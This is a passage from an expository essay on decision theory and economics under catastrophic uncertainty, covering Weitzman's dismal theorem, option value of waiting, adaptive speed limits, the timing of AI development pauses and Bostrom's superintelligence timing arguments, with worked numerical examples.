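The numbers in the last column keep growing, so the total is infinite. More data make the probabilities shrink faster, but no finite amount is enough, because exponential growth eventually overtakes any power. Taken literally, the result means people today should give up any amount of consumption to guarantee their descendants one more unit. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis breaks down because it cannot weigh a finite cost against an infinite benefit.

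The infinity comes from levels of consumption at which nobody could be alive. Weitzman therefore adds a floor, which stands for death or the end of civilisation. He derives it from a number λ, the rate at which a society would trade consumption for a lower chance of its own destruction. For one person's life, studies suggest a λ of about 100 times yearly consumption. For a civilisation, nobody knows. When η is 2, his equations imply that the share of consumption worth paying to remove a probability *p* of catastrophe is

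*w* = *p*λ / (1 + *p*λ).

Weitzman reports that with a *p* of 0.5% and a λ of 1,000, society should pay 83% of its consumption. With a λ of 100 it should pay 33%, and with a λ of 10,000 it should pay 98%. The answer is no longer infinite, but it now depends on λ, which nobody can measure.

Uncertainty about *p* itself has no effect in this formula. An even chance that *p* is 0% or 1% also justifies paying 83%. Not knowing the spread matters only because it makes *p* higher than analysts would otherwise think. The case for paying so much comes mostly from the size of λ.

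Weitzman thought his theorem called for more caution about emissions, but he admitted that he could not say how much more. He did not conclude that governments should spend everything on the climate. He put the burden of proof on analysts who leave out the extremes. In a later reply to critics, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technicalities.

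### Nordhaus and Manzi

William Nordhaus, another economist, examined the theorem in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) and *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). He found that it needs two strong conditions. As consumption approaches zero, utility must fall without limit and probability must shrink slowly enough. In his simplified version, the probability of a very low consumption level *c* is proportional to *c*ᵐ, and the expected loss is finite whenever *m* + 2 is greater than η. The loss is therefore finite when *m* is 1.5 and η is 2.5, even though the tail is fat, but infinite when *m* is 1 and η is 3.5.

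Nordhaus considers the first condition unrealistic. Suppose an asteroid might wipe out all consumption, and governments could deflect it for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's utility function without the floor, they should pay even if the probability were 10 to the power of −1,000,000. Nordhaus would treat the loss as extremely large but finite, because societies tolerate tiny chances of disaster when prevention would be ruinously expensive.

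He also points out that the theorem does not include policies. If no affordable measure could prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes should not affect which measure we choose, however much they add to the expected loss.

On the second condition, Nordhaus looked at past collapses in consumption and found that the probability of larger collapses falls too fast for the theorem to apply. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the record includes only collapses that economies survived. *Testing the Dismal Theorem* instead examined climate damage estimates from three widely used models. Two did not support the theorem, and the third supported it only when the analyst gave the distant future nearly as much weight as the present.

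The writer Jim Manzi objected that Weitzman had produced an elaborate version of the precautionary principle. If greater ignorance always justified greater spending, someone who knew nothing should spend everything she had on whichever danger she understood least. In passages that Grist quotes at length, Manzi agreed that more uncertainty in climate forecasts strengthens the case for action. But he rejected the step from "our probabilities may be wrong" to unlimited spending.

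His objection is strongest when several dangers compete. If the expected loss from each one is infinite, no calculation can rank them, and critics cited in *Decision theory and the doom scenario of climate catastrophe* (2016) say the trade-offs would be undefined. Weitzman responds by asking how much people know about each danger. Astronomers know the orbits of many asteroids and how often large ones have hit the Earth, which keeps the estimated probability of a catastrophic impact low. He is also fairly relaxed about genetically modified crops because natural selection has already tried out countless mutations, though Taleb and colleagues regard these crops as a threat of ruin. He includes "runaway computer systems" in his list of possible catastrophes but does not assess them. His approach makes it possible to rank the dangers, but only by bringing back rough estimates of the odds.

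### The argument reaches AI

In October 2010, a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, summarised Weitzman's theorem and Manzi's reply, and warned against similarly using uncertainty alone to justify caution about AI. The comment was on *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), a post about a sceptical essay by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The commenter argued that such caution would require little direct spending but might mean forgoing a very valuable technology. If uncertainty alone could justify that sacrifice, it could also justify devoting all our time to murderous aliens or killer vacuum cleaners. The commenter supported spending money on deflecting asteroids because an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits favours it.

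Another commenter replied that the talk about uncertainty was "a red herring" and that the answer depended on two other things. The first is the value of the future. If the value of an outcome rises in proportion to the number of people who will ever live, even a small chance of extinction outweighs large costs today. In this commenter's view, Weitzman had quietly built in the same conclusion by giving people an infinite dislike of death, and anyone who rejects it can limit how much a loss counts, as Nordhaus did. The second is that effort put into one existential risk is not available for another, and society could also save its resources until it knew more.

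The formula with λ supports this reply, because the payment in it depends on how likely and how bad the catastrophe is, not on whether people are sure of the likelihood. The first commenter also largely accepted that the Singularity Institute's case rested on reasons for thinking that safe AI is hard to build. Such reasons can raise *p*₀, unlike the mere ability to imagine a disaster.

### Pascal's mugging and tiny probabilities

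Giving the future enormous value also causes a problem. Elsewhere in the LessWrong thread, someone asked whether people should still care about a disaster whose probability was one divided by a number too large to write out. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI researcher, had described a puzzle of this kind, which he called Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magical powers to kill a vast number of people if he doesn't get it. Suppose his victim thinks there is a one in 10²⁰ chance that he is telling the truth. If he threatens to kill 10³⁰ people, paying him prevents 10¹⁰ expected deaths. If she thinks the threat is even less likely, he can threaten more people.

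She can escape by becoming more sceptical at least as fast as the number grows. She can also limit how bad she considers any outcome, although she will then care very little whether a disaster kills one trillion people or two. Or she can ignore probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a million.

Thresholds of this sort are common in regulation, but risks that each fall below the threshold can add up to a large risk, as in Vredenburgh's series of AI models. Weitzman considers such thresholds arbitrary because they treat a small, imprecise probability as exactly zero.

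The break-even rule depends on how much an action reduces a risk. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction is not in the position of the mugger's victim, but a particular donation or law might reduce that chance by only one part in a billion. Thorstad discusses Bostrom's estimate that lowering the probability of extinction by one-millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Bostrom assumes that 10¹⁶ people could live over the next billion years and multiplies that by 10⁻⁸. Thorstad objects that this reduction is larger than it sounds. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting a billion years, the risk of extinction would have to stay below about two in a million per century, while many people who worry about extinction put the risk at 15–20% for this century alone.

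### Several catastrophes at once

The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck studied the competition between risks in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015). They showed that a society that assesses each catastrophe separately can make serious mistakes, even if every assessment is correct.

Suppose society faces ten dangers. Removing any one of them would be worth 10% of consumption, for good, and would cost 9%. Each project passes on its own. But as society removes dangers, its future grows safer and richer, so the next removal does less good. Meanwhile each payment leaves people poorer and makes the next one hurt more. With an η of 2, Martin and Pindyck's equations imply that removing *m* dangers changes welfare by as much as multiplying everyone's consumption by

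(1 + *m*/9) × 0.91ᵐ.

This is 1.011 for one danger, 1.012 for two and 1.005 for three. For all ten it is 0.82, which is as bad as losing 18% of consumption. Society should remove two dangers and live with the other eight. A government therefore has to choose its projects as a set, and caution about one technology might be worthwhile if that technology were the only danger but still not belong in the set.

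Risks of extinction interact in another way, because people saved from one may die from the next. In Thorstad's example, a $250 billion programme lowers the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1% in every century. If that risk is one in 10,000 per century and the total risk of extinction is 1%, his formula gives a cost of about $25 for each year of life saved. If the total risk is 20%, the cost is about $10,000, well above his benchmark of about $100 for the best health charities. So reducing one small risk can be less worthwhile when the total risk is high. This assumes the total risk stays constant. If it will soon fall permanently to a low level, surviving the present century is worth far more.

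### Cowen and Alexander on radical uncertainty

In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the economist Tyler Cowen argued on his blog that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical technology, just as people in Gutenberg's time could not foresee those of printing. He recommended radical agnosticism, treating every specific scenario as unlikely and extinction through AI as one distant possibility among many. He still favored going ahead with AI. He argued that a long period of American dominance and slow technological change was ending anyway, and that since nobody could preserve it, people might as well get something in return for the upheaval.

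Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied within days. He accused Cowen of the "safe uncertainty fallacy", inferring that things will be fine because we have no idea how they will go. If astronomers saw a huge alien starship approaching the Earth, nobody could predict what it would do, but that uncertainty would not be a reason to relax. Alexander added that someone who knows nothing about a claim should give it a probability of 50%. Anyone who gives extinction a much lower probability therefore needs an argument about AI, since ignorance alone would not support the lower number.

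Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't make a danger small. Even if each scenario is unlikely, the total risk can be large. For example, 200 separate ways for AI to cause extinction, each with a probability of 0.1%, would add up to a 20% chance if no two could happen together. His 50% is harder to defend, because it depends on how one lists the possibilities. Dividing the probability equally gives extinction 50% if the list is extinction and survival, but a third if it is extinction, stagnation and prosperity. Total ignorance gives no reason to prefer either list, so it doesn't support any particular number, high or low.

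Cowen's better argument is about whether the world can stay as it is. If it is heading into upheaval even without advanced AI, the dangers of that upheaval belong in the comparison, and uncertainty about one side doesn't settle which is safer. But this isn't enough to reject caution. Even if nobody can preserve the present order, governments might still be able to require tests or delay a release by six months, and each measure has its own effect on the risk.

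People also can't stay agnostic about the odds once they have to decide. Cowen had already made this point himself in *Critique of Marty Weitzman on uncertainty* (2008), where he agreed with Manzi that the meaning of probability is murky but argued that we still have to act on probability estimates "as if" they were sound. A government that weighs only expected value and rejects a safeguard is acting as if the reduction in risk were too small to justify the cost, whether or not any official would estimate that reduction.

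## When is it worth waiting to learn more?

A government that has to act on uncertain odds may be able to wait until it knows more, instead of going ahead or giving up. Economists first worked out the value of waiting for projects that nobody can undo, such as building on wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year found that analysts who ignore the prospect of learning judge such projects too favourably. These analysts leave out option value, the extra worth of keeping a choice open until more is known.

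### A two-period example

Suppose a new technology is harmless with probability 0.9 and disastrous with probability 0.1. If it is harmless, it yields 10 units of benefit in each of two periods. If it is disastrous, it costs 100 units once people deploy it, and nobody can withdraw it. Deploying it now is worth

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8.

Now suppose researchers will know by the start of the second period whether the technology is harmless. A government that waits will deploy it only if it is, and will then get one period of benefits. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, slightly more than deploying now.

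If researchers learn nothing in the first period, deploying in the second is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the government would never deploy and waiting would be worth 0. The delay is the same length whether or not researchers learn anything, but it is worthwhile only if they do.

The option value here is 9, the difference between the value of waiting with the prospect of learning and without it. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it as the average value of the best choices people would make once they knew the truth, minus the value of the best choice they could make knowing only the averages. It can't be negative, because someone who has seen the evidence can still choose whatever she would have chosen without it. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, replaced uncertain future benefits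 with their averages.

Waiting can be the wrong choice even when option value is positive. If the disaster would cause a loss of only 50 units, deploying now is worth 13 and waiting to learn the truth is worth 9. Late deployment without new information would be worth 4, so option value is 5, but the government should still deploy now. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, accuse another economist of confusing option value with the net advantage of waiting. They point out that Arrow and Fisher claimed only that irreversibility lowers an action's benefits, not that an irreversible action must be wrong.

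### How bad the loss is and how good the test is

Waiting one period gives up 9 units of expected benefit and avoids an expected loss of one-tenth of the damage. If waiting provides perfect information, it is therefore better than deploying immediately whenever the damage exceeds 90 units, which is the break-even rule applied to delay.

Real tests miss some dangers, so suppose that a test always passes a harmless technology but catches only some disastrous ones. The last column gives the minimum share of disastrous technologies the test must catch for waiting to be the best choice.

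| Damage if disastrous | Deploy now | Wait and learn the truth | Share of disasters the test must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13 | 9 | No test is good enough |
| 100 | 8 | 9 | Over 90% |
| 150 | 3 | 9 | Over 60% |
| 180 | 0 | 9 | Over 50% |
| 300 | −12 | 9 | Over 70% |
| 1,000 | −82 | 9 | Over 91% |

The share of disasters that a test must catch to justify waiting falls at first as the damage grows, because even a mediocre test is better than deploying blindly. Once the damage exceeds 180 units, the government would rather never deploy than deploy now, so a test is useful only if passing it would justify deployment. If the damage is 1,000 units and the test catches 80% of disasters, the government should not deploy even after a pass, so waiting for that test is pointless and a pause that depends on it is in effect a ban.

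False alarms also reduce the value of waiting for a test. If a disaster would do 100 units of damage, even a test that catches every disaster isn't worth waiting for when it rejects more than one in nine harmless technologies.

A longer future does not by itself justify a longer study. If the technology would yield benefits for 20 periods instead of two, deploying now would be worth 170, waiting one period to learn the truth would be worth 171, and waiting two periods would be worth only 162. The answer changes if the disaster would also destroy everything people might enjoy later, because the damage then grows with the length of the future.

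### Precaution can be irreversible too

Spending on a precaution may be as hard to reverse as the loss of a forest. The OECD notes that a policy's costs can be irreversible when the money goes to equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet. Delaying the precaution therefore also has option value, since waiting might show that the expense was unnecessary.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a chemical from an existing factory is harmful. A purification plant that has no other use would cost 5 units. Without the plant, a harmful chemical would do 20 units of damage in the first year and 80 afterwards. If nobody will learn more, the government should build at once for 5, since on average building a year later would cost 7 and never building would cost 10. But if researchers will know the truth in a year, the government can wait and build only if the chemical proves harmful, at an average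 cost of 0.1 × (20 + 5) = 2.5. The prospect of learning is then a reason to postpone the precaution, unless the first year's damage would exceed 45 units.

The economist Charles Kolstad examined both effects for greenhouse gases in the 1990s. Emissions stay in the atmosphere for a long time, but a country that builds equipment to cut them can't get its money back if warming turns out to be mild. He found that the money sunk into equipment could matter more, because a country that has emitted too much can often make up for it with deeper cuts later. This reasoning doesn't apply to extinction, because nothing done later can make up for it.

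Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. In the two-period example, it permanently forfeits the first period's benefits. Oil left in the ground, by contrast, can still be extracted later. If the technology likewise yielded its full 20 units whenever people deployed it, waiting to learn the truth would be worth 18 and would forfeit nothing. At the other extreme, a delayed cure for a fatal disease comes too late for everyone who dies during the wait.

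### When does expected learning justify more caution?

So far we have assumed that the government must choose between full deployment and none. When it can choose how much of an activity to allow, as with emissions, expecting to learn more has two opposite effects. It makes flexibility more valuable, which favours allowing less now. But people who will learn in time to adapt have less reason to keep something in reserve. For example, a household that fears a drought might store less water if it expects a forecast early enough to start rationing.

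In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein gave a condition for deciding which effect is stronger. An analyst plots how much one more unit of the activity today would raise or lower later welfare at each probability of harm that people might believe in by then. If the curve bends downward, the prospect of better information is a reason to do less of the activity today, and if it bends upward, to do more. If it bends downward in some places and upward in others, the condition doesn't settle the question.

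The two-period example satisfies the condition for caution. If the technology later looks safe, having deployed it early makes no difference to the second period, because the government would deploy it then anyway. If it looks dangerous, early deployment makes the second period worse in proportion to the danger. As the danger increases, the effect of early deployment is therefore flat at first and then falls, so its curve bends downward.

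Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich asked the same question in 2000 about a pollutant that builds up and does unknown damage. Leaving irreversibility aside, they found that expected learning justifies less pollution today only if people's prudence (how much uncertainty makes them save) is more than twice their risk aversion. With the utility function Weitzman used, risk aversion is η/*c* and prudence is (η + 1)/*c*, so the condition is η + 1 > 2η, or η < 1. If η is 2, as in the earlier examples, the prospect of better science would be a reason to pollute slightly more now.

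*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* is more favourable to caution. It concludes that the case for restraint holds more widely than economists had recognised, and always holds if information becomes more valuable as people keep more flexibility. The case fails when people are very unwilling to let consumption vary between periods, which means a high η in Weitzman's function. On both findings, the prospect of learning more supports restraint most clearly when the choice is all or nothing and irreversible.

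### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Waiting alone may not reveal whether a technology is dangerous. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish independent learning, which can happen without going ahead with the project, from dependent learning, which can't. Biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without felling the forest, but an oil company usually has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field holds enough oil. If people can get the information only through development, the case for *some* development is stronger.

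How much development to allow depends on how large a trial has to be. Suppose the government learns nothing by waiting, but can learn whether the technology is safe by deploying it at 5% of full scale in the first period. If both benefits and harms shrink with the scale, the trial is worth 0.9 × (0.5 + 10) − 0.1 × 5 = 8.95, more than the 8 from deploying fully at once. But if the technology can spread by itself, even a small trial risks the full loss of 100. The trial is then worth −0.55, and the government should not run it. Goertzel's plan to learn about safety from early AI systems also assumes that small systems can do only small harm.

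Gans (2024) notes that his fellow economists usually worry that people adopt new technologies too slowly, while advocates of a pause think people are adopting AI too fast. He favours faster adoption when regulators learn about harms mainly from real use, especially if they can reverse adoption, because problems then surface sooner. Fisher and Hanemann thought that in environmental decisions people can more often learn about harms without going ahead with a project, because the main doubts concern damage that scientists can study separately. Whether this is possible for AI depends on the harm. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model helps someone make a weapon, but they cannot easily test how a decade of use would affect schools.

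### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem with learning about a technology by using it. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, the motor car, a British royal commission early in the twentieth century regarded dust from unsurfaced roads as the car's most serious problem. Cities later grew up around the car, and its larger problems became much harder to solve.

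Collingridge recommended keeping technologies easy to correct instead of trying to predict their effects. In the two-period example, suppose the government can withdraw a disastrous technology after one period, limiting the total loss to 20 instead of 100. Deploying now is then worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 16, compared with 9 for waiting. Deploying remains better as long as the loss with withdrawal is below 90. Collingridge's advice is less useful if the first serious failure could be irreversible, or if users become dependent on the technology before anyone notices the harm.

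### Why adoption might start slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) also assumes that adoption can be hard to reverse. Their example is secondary schools, which might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that the chatbots harmed learning. In their model, a new technology raises productivity in many sectors but might cause a disaster, and society learns about the danger over time.

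Each year without trouble makes a disaster seem less likely. Suppose people start with a 10% belief that a technology is dangerous, and that if it is, the danger has a 50% chance of becoming apparent each year. Their belief falls to 5.3% after one year without trouble, 1.4% after three, and 0.3% after five. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology in a few sectors at first and in more as confidence grows. Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption typically accelerates under this policy.

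Their most surprising result is that a faster-growing technology can call for slower adoption, if the damage is large and grows in proportion to productivity. For example, adopting now might yield 10 units this year but carry an 8% chance of a disaster next year that costs ten times next year's yield. Waiting a year would reveal whether the disaster would happen. If the yield grows by 10%, the expected damage is 0.08 × 110 = 8.8, which is less than the 10 units gained, so adopting now is worthwhile. If it grows by 50%, the expected damage is 0.08 × 150 = 12, and waiting is better, because faster growth raises the later damage but not this year's gain.

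Firms adopt a technology too early when they don't bear all of the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. Applying the same regulation to every sector helps, but it generally can't produce the best path of adoption because the sectors differ. The weak point of the model is its assumption that people learn at the same rate however little they use the technology. In practice, people learn little from a year without accidents if hardly anyone has used the technology.

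### Adaptive speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by waiting and learning by use in one model. In each period, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology and can never reverse that increase. Wider use increases the technology's benefit to society if it is good and its harm if it is bad. The firm learns by scaling up and by letting time pass, and it knows at least as much as the regulator. The two kinds of information may overlap, since some side effects appear only after many people have used a technology for a long time.

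The firm also takes more risk than society would want, because it doesn't bear all the harm or because it captures an outsized share of the gains. Suppose society would gain 10 units from a good technology and lose 100 from a bad one, while the firm would gain 10 but bear only 20 of the loss. The firm will deploy if it thinks the technology is more than 67% likely to be good, whereas society should require more than 91%.

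An adaptive speed limit works as follows:

1. The regulator works out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information.
2. It forbids the firm to go beyond that path in each period, but lets the firm go more slowly and charges it nothing for staying within the limit.
3. As use of the technology and the passing of time reveal more, the regulator moves the limit according to that plan.

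Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no other policy of taxes or limits offers a better worst-case guarantee. The regulator doesn't need to know how the firm learns or exactly how much extra risk it likes. In the first half of the proof, the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, so no policy can do better than the regulator's own path. In the second half, the firm knows more. If it goes more slowly than the limit allows, it must have a reason, such as bad news or the prospect of learning something important soon. A danger that deters the firm should deter society even more, so the firm's slowness never leaves society worse off than the regulator's path would have.

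The second theorem assumes a finite number of possible technology levels. It shows that, among policies with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never later have reason to replace. With other policies, the firm could speed up or hold back to influence the rules it expects next. This matters because real governments often can't bind their successors.

Neither theorem determines how fast the limit should be. To find its own path, the regulator needs a starting probability that the technology is good, and people disagree about that probability under deep uncertainty. The model has only one firm, so it leaves out rivals beyond the regulator's reach. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them.

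In June 2026, they judged the 2023 call for a pause premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from building them. The second reason is stronger, because a good outcome is weak evidence that going ahead was wise. In the two-period example, deployment turns out well nine times in ten even though waiting is the better choice.

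Koh and Sanguanmoo also extend the model to the case where people make the technology safer while society waits. A bad technology may then become good, though more slowly at a larger scale. The adaptive limit still has both of its properties.

### Should safety research come before further development?

The usefulness of this extra time depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI laboratory that divides its growing computing power among customers, research on more capable models, and safety research. The paper covers a takeoff from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. Some of the danger comes from operating the current model and grows with the time spent on it, and the rest comes from advancing to a stronger model.

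Gan measures the total danger ahead by a number *A*, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*⁻ᴬ. If a month of safety research removes a fraction *m* of all later danger, and keeping the current model running for that month adds danger *w*, the pause reduces total danger by about

*m* × *A* − *w*.

In his scenario, the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, so *A* starts at 1.386. With *m* at 0.086 and *w* at 0.002, the first month of a pause is worth about 0.117, which lowers the probability to about 72%. Takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, and a pause that begins after month 15.9 raises the risk, because the current model is already dangerous and there is little future danger left for the new knowledge to reduce.

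If researchers learn nothing while waiting, *m* is zero and waiting only adds danger, unless something else improves. In Gan's scenario, computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the laboratory later gets through the more dangerous levels in less time. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points even without learning. That result would weaken or reverse if rapid progress were disproportionately dangerous.

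Learning first is not always best, because research on stronger models may be more productive and lessons from a weak model may not apply to a strong one. For example, a method for inspecting one system could be useless on a successor built differently. Gan models this loss by assuming that a share of safety knowledge disappears as capability rises. If half the knowledge remains at the end of the takeoff, about 84% remains after the first quarter of the rise in capability.

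He then compares starting dates for a 12-month pause, during which the laboratory moves the computing power it had used for capability research to safety:

| Productivity of safety research by the end of takeoff | Early knowledge that survives | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
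| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Whether safety research stays useful matters much more here than when the pause begins. Postponing the pause helps noticeably only when both research becomes more productive and early knowledge fades, and even then it adds only about 3 points. Losing half the knowledge lowers the result by about 16 points when productivity is unchanged.

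A regulator may also want to promise that the monthly risk will never exceed a ceiling and that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late. Under Gan's assumptions, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling without safety research, so researchers must halve it nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if safety research gets all the computing power, so they need at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings would take more than 30 months and the regulator could not keep both promises under any policy.

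He also constructs a policy that works if research is at least 0.69 times as productive. The laboratory spends a year on safety alone and then repeats its original development path. Because its computing power has quadrupled by then, development takes an eighth of that power instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. At that minimum productivity, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services.

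These figures rest on assumptions, so they are not evidence that a pause would work. Gan takes the initial risk of 75% from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and he sets the productivity of research by assuming that a year's pause with the usual amount of safety work would lower the risk to 40%. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. Gan also notes that the median risk estimates in surveys of AI researchers are only 5% to 10%. The best starting dates in the table don't depend on the initial risk, but they do depend on how quickly knowledge grows and fades.

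### Can safeguards make a later failure worse?

If people learn from small failures, a safeguard that prevents those failures could also prevent the learning. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI safety*, go further and argue that safety measures can themselves be dangerous. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. A bystander should refuse to give it to her, because the chalk won't prevent the fall but will let her climb higher first, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones.

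The argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

It follows that we should not adopt the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, in which plausible premises lead to an implausible conclusion. They ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false. They don't apply the argument to measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

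Optimists reject the first premise. Suppose a failure now would do 10 units of harm and a later one 1,000. A safeguard that only postpones failure is a mistake, but one that might prevent it altogether is worthwhile if it works more than 99% of the time. If the later failure would do only 30 units of harm, the threshold falls to two-thirds. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can become reliable enough, because it depends on fallible people and equipment, improvements get harder as it nears perfection, and even a brief lapse could be disastrous once AI is very powerful. But these points show only that perfect safety is unlikely. As with the rule against ruin, failure is certain in the long run only if the yearly risk doesn't fall fast enough.

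The second premise also has a limit. Cappelen and colleagues concede that once the climber is high enough for a fall to kill her, climbing higher can't make the fall worse. They think the harm from AI may have no such limit, since AI could torture people instead of killing them. But if extinction is the worst realistic outcome, then once AI can cause it, a safeguard that delays the failure doesn't make the failure worse and gives people more years to live.

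Other replies concern what happens after the first failure, since a serious accident might teach people to prevent the next one. Cappelen and colleagues answer that their reasoning applies again to each new climb, and that people and institutions may adapt too slowly. The first answer assumes that the climbs are alike. If an early accident led governments to impose lasting controls, later climbs would be different. But that would be a reason to prefer a small accident early, which supports refusing chalk.

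They also consider a terrorist who will attack a village, then a town, then a city, where we can save only the village. Saving it spares 2,000 people, but the first attack is then the larger one on the town. They accept that the size of the first disaster is the wrong measure in this case. They reply that with AI, a small disaster might prevent a larger one, and systems that look safe might attract investment and bring the final disaster closer.

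The argument is weaker against measures that limit damage. Cappelen and colleagues concede that fixing handles to the cliff could be a great idea, because the climber can grab them as she falls. She may fall from higher up and still be hurt less. Similarly, an AI developer could restrict what a system can access, so that a failure does less harm even if the system is more powerful. The argument is strongest against safeguards that suppress small failures and give developers the confidence to continue, without reducing the harm a large failure would do.

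One reader of Cappelen and colleagues' LessWrong post objected that the main safety measure people propose is to pause or halt development. A halt stops the climber at four feet, so the third premise fails for as long as the halt lasts. If she resumes climbing with nothing learned and no handles fixed to the rock, the halt will only have postponed the same fall.

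## How much delay is a reduction in risk worth?

Even if waiting makes a technology safer, how long to wait depends largely on whose lives count. On the person-affecting view, outcomes matter only for how they affect people who already exist or will exist whatever we choose. On the impersonal view, the lives of all possible future people count, including those whose existence depends on our choice. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point can be worth more than ten million years of delay on the impersonal view, but less than one year on the person-affecting view.

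### Ten million years for one percentage point

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins by estimating how many possible lives are lost while humanity delays settling the stars. Our galactic supercluster holds about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each, more than ten trillion possible lives are lost with every second of delay. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10³⁸ lives per century. A utilitarian who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible therefore seems to have an overwhelming reason to speed up technology.

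He draws the opposite conclusion, because a delay loses only part of the future while extinction loses all of it. Suppose the future would last a billion years and every year would be equally valuable. Raising the chance of getting that future by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of up to ten million years, which is 1% of a billion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so the true figure is higher, and no delay that people could realistically cause would last nearly that long.

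The calculation does not discount the future. If people valued everything 1% less for each year of waiting, reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth only about one year of delay. Bostrom thinks his conclusion can hold with some discounting, but a constant rate of 1% a year would reduce his figure by a factor of ten million.

The calculation also assumes that nothing else destroys humanity in the meantime. If other causes had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year, humanity would have about one chance in 22,000 of surviving a wait of ten million years. The ten-million-year figure shows how much delay would be as bad as a given risk, and is not a recommended delay. On the impersonal view, the main drawback of waiting is the risk of extinction from other causes, rather than the time that the stars go unsettled.

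On the person-affecting view, extinction is bad only because it cuts lives short. If nobody alive today could expect to benefit from settling space, extinction would deprive each person of perhaps 40 years of life on average. Bostrom considers that a disaster on the scale of poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but not the only priority. But some people alive today might benefit if technology halted ageing in time, and he thinks forecasts are too unreliable to put the chance of this below 1%. Extinction would deprive these people of a much longer life, but so would dying of old age before the technology arrived. Anyone who holds the person-affecting view therefore has to weigh speed against safety.

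### Why a 97% risk can raise life expectancy

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tried to weigh the reduction in risk from delaying superintelligence against the harm of the delay. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that superintelligence might cure. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a player who declines to pull the trigger is safe.

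His first model is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 more years to live on average. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of going badly, launching raises life expectancy when

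(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when *x* is below about 97%.

Most of that tolerance for risk comes from the 1,400 years. If success only raised life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the threshold rises to 67% if those 60 years are twice as good as life today, and to 93% if they are ten times as good.

The threshold also depends on giving the year 3000 the same weight as next year. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the 1,400 years count as about 33, and the 40 years as about 18. Launching is then worthwhile only if the risk is below 44%.

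Even the 97% applies only if the choice is now or never. A patient who would accept a very dangerous operation to avoid certain death should still postpone it if a better surgeon will be available on Monday.

### A rule for how long to wait

Suppose that people can launch whenever they like, that safety research keeps lowering the risk, and that they want only the highest chance of reaching a good outcome. Write *p*(*t*) for the risk of launching after *t* years and *h* for the yearly background hazard. Their chance of success is

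*e*⁻ʰᵗ × (1 − *p*(*t*)).

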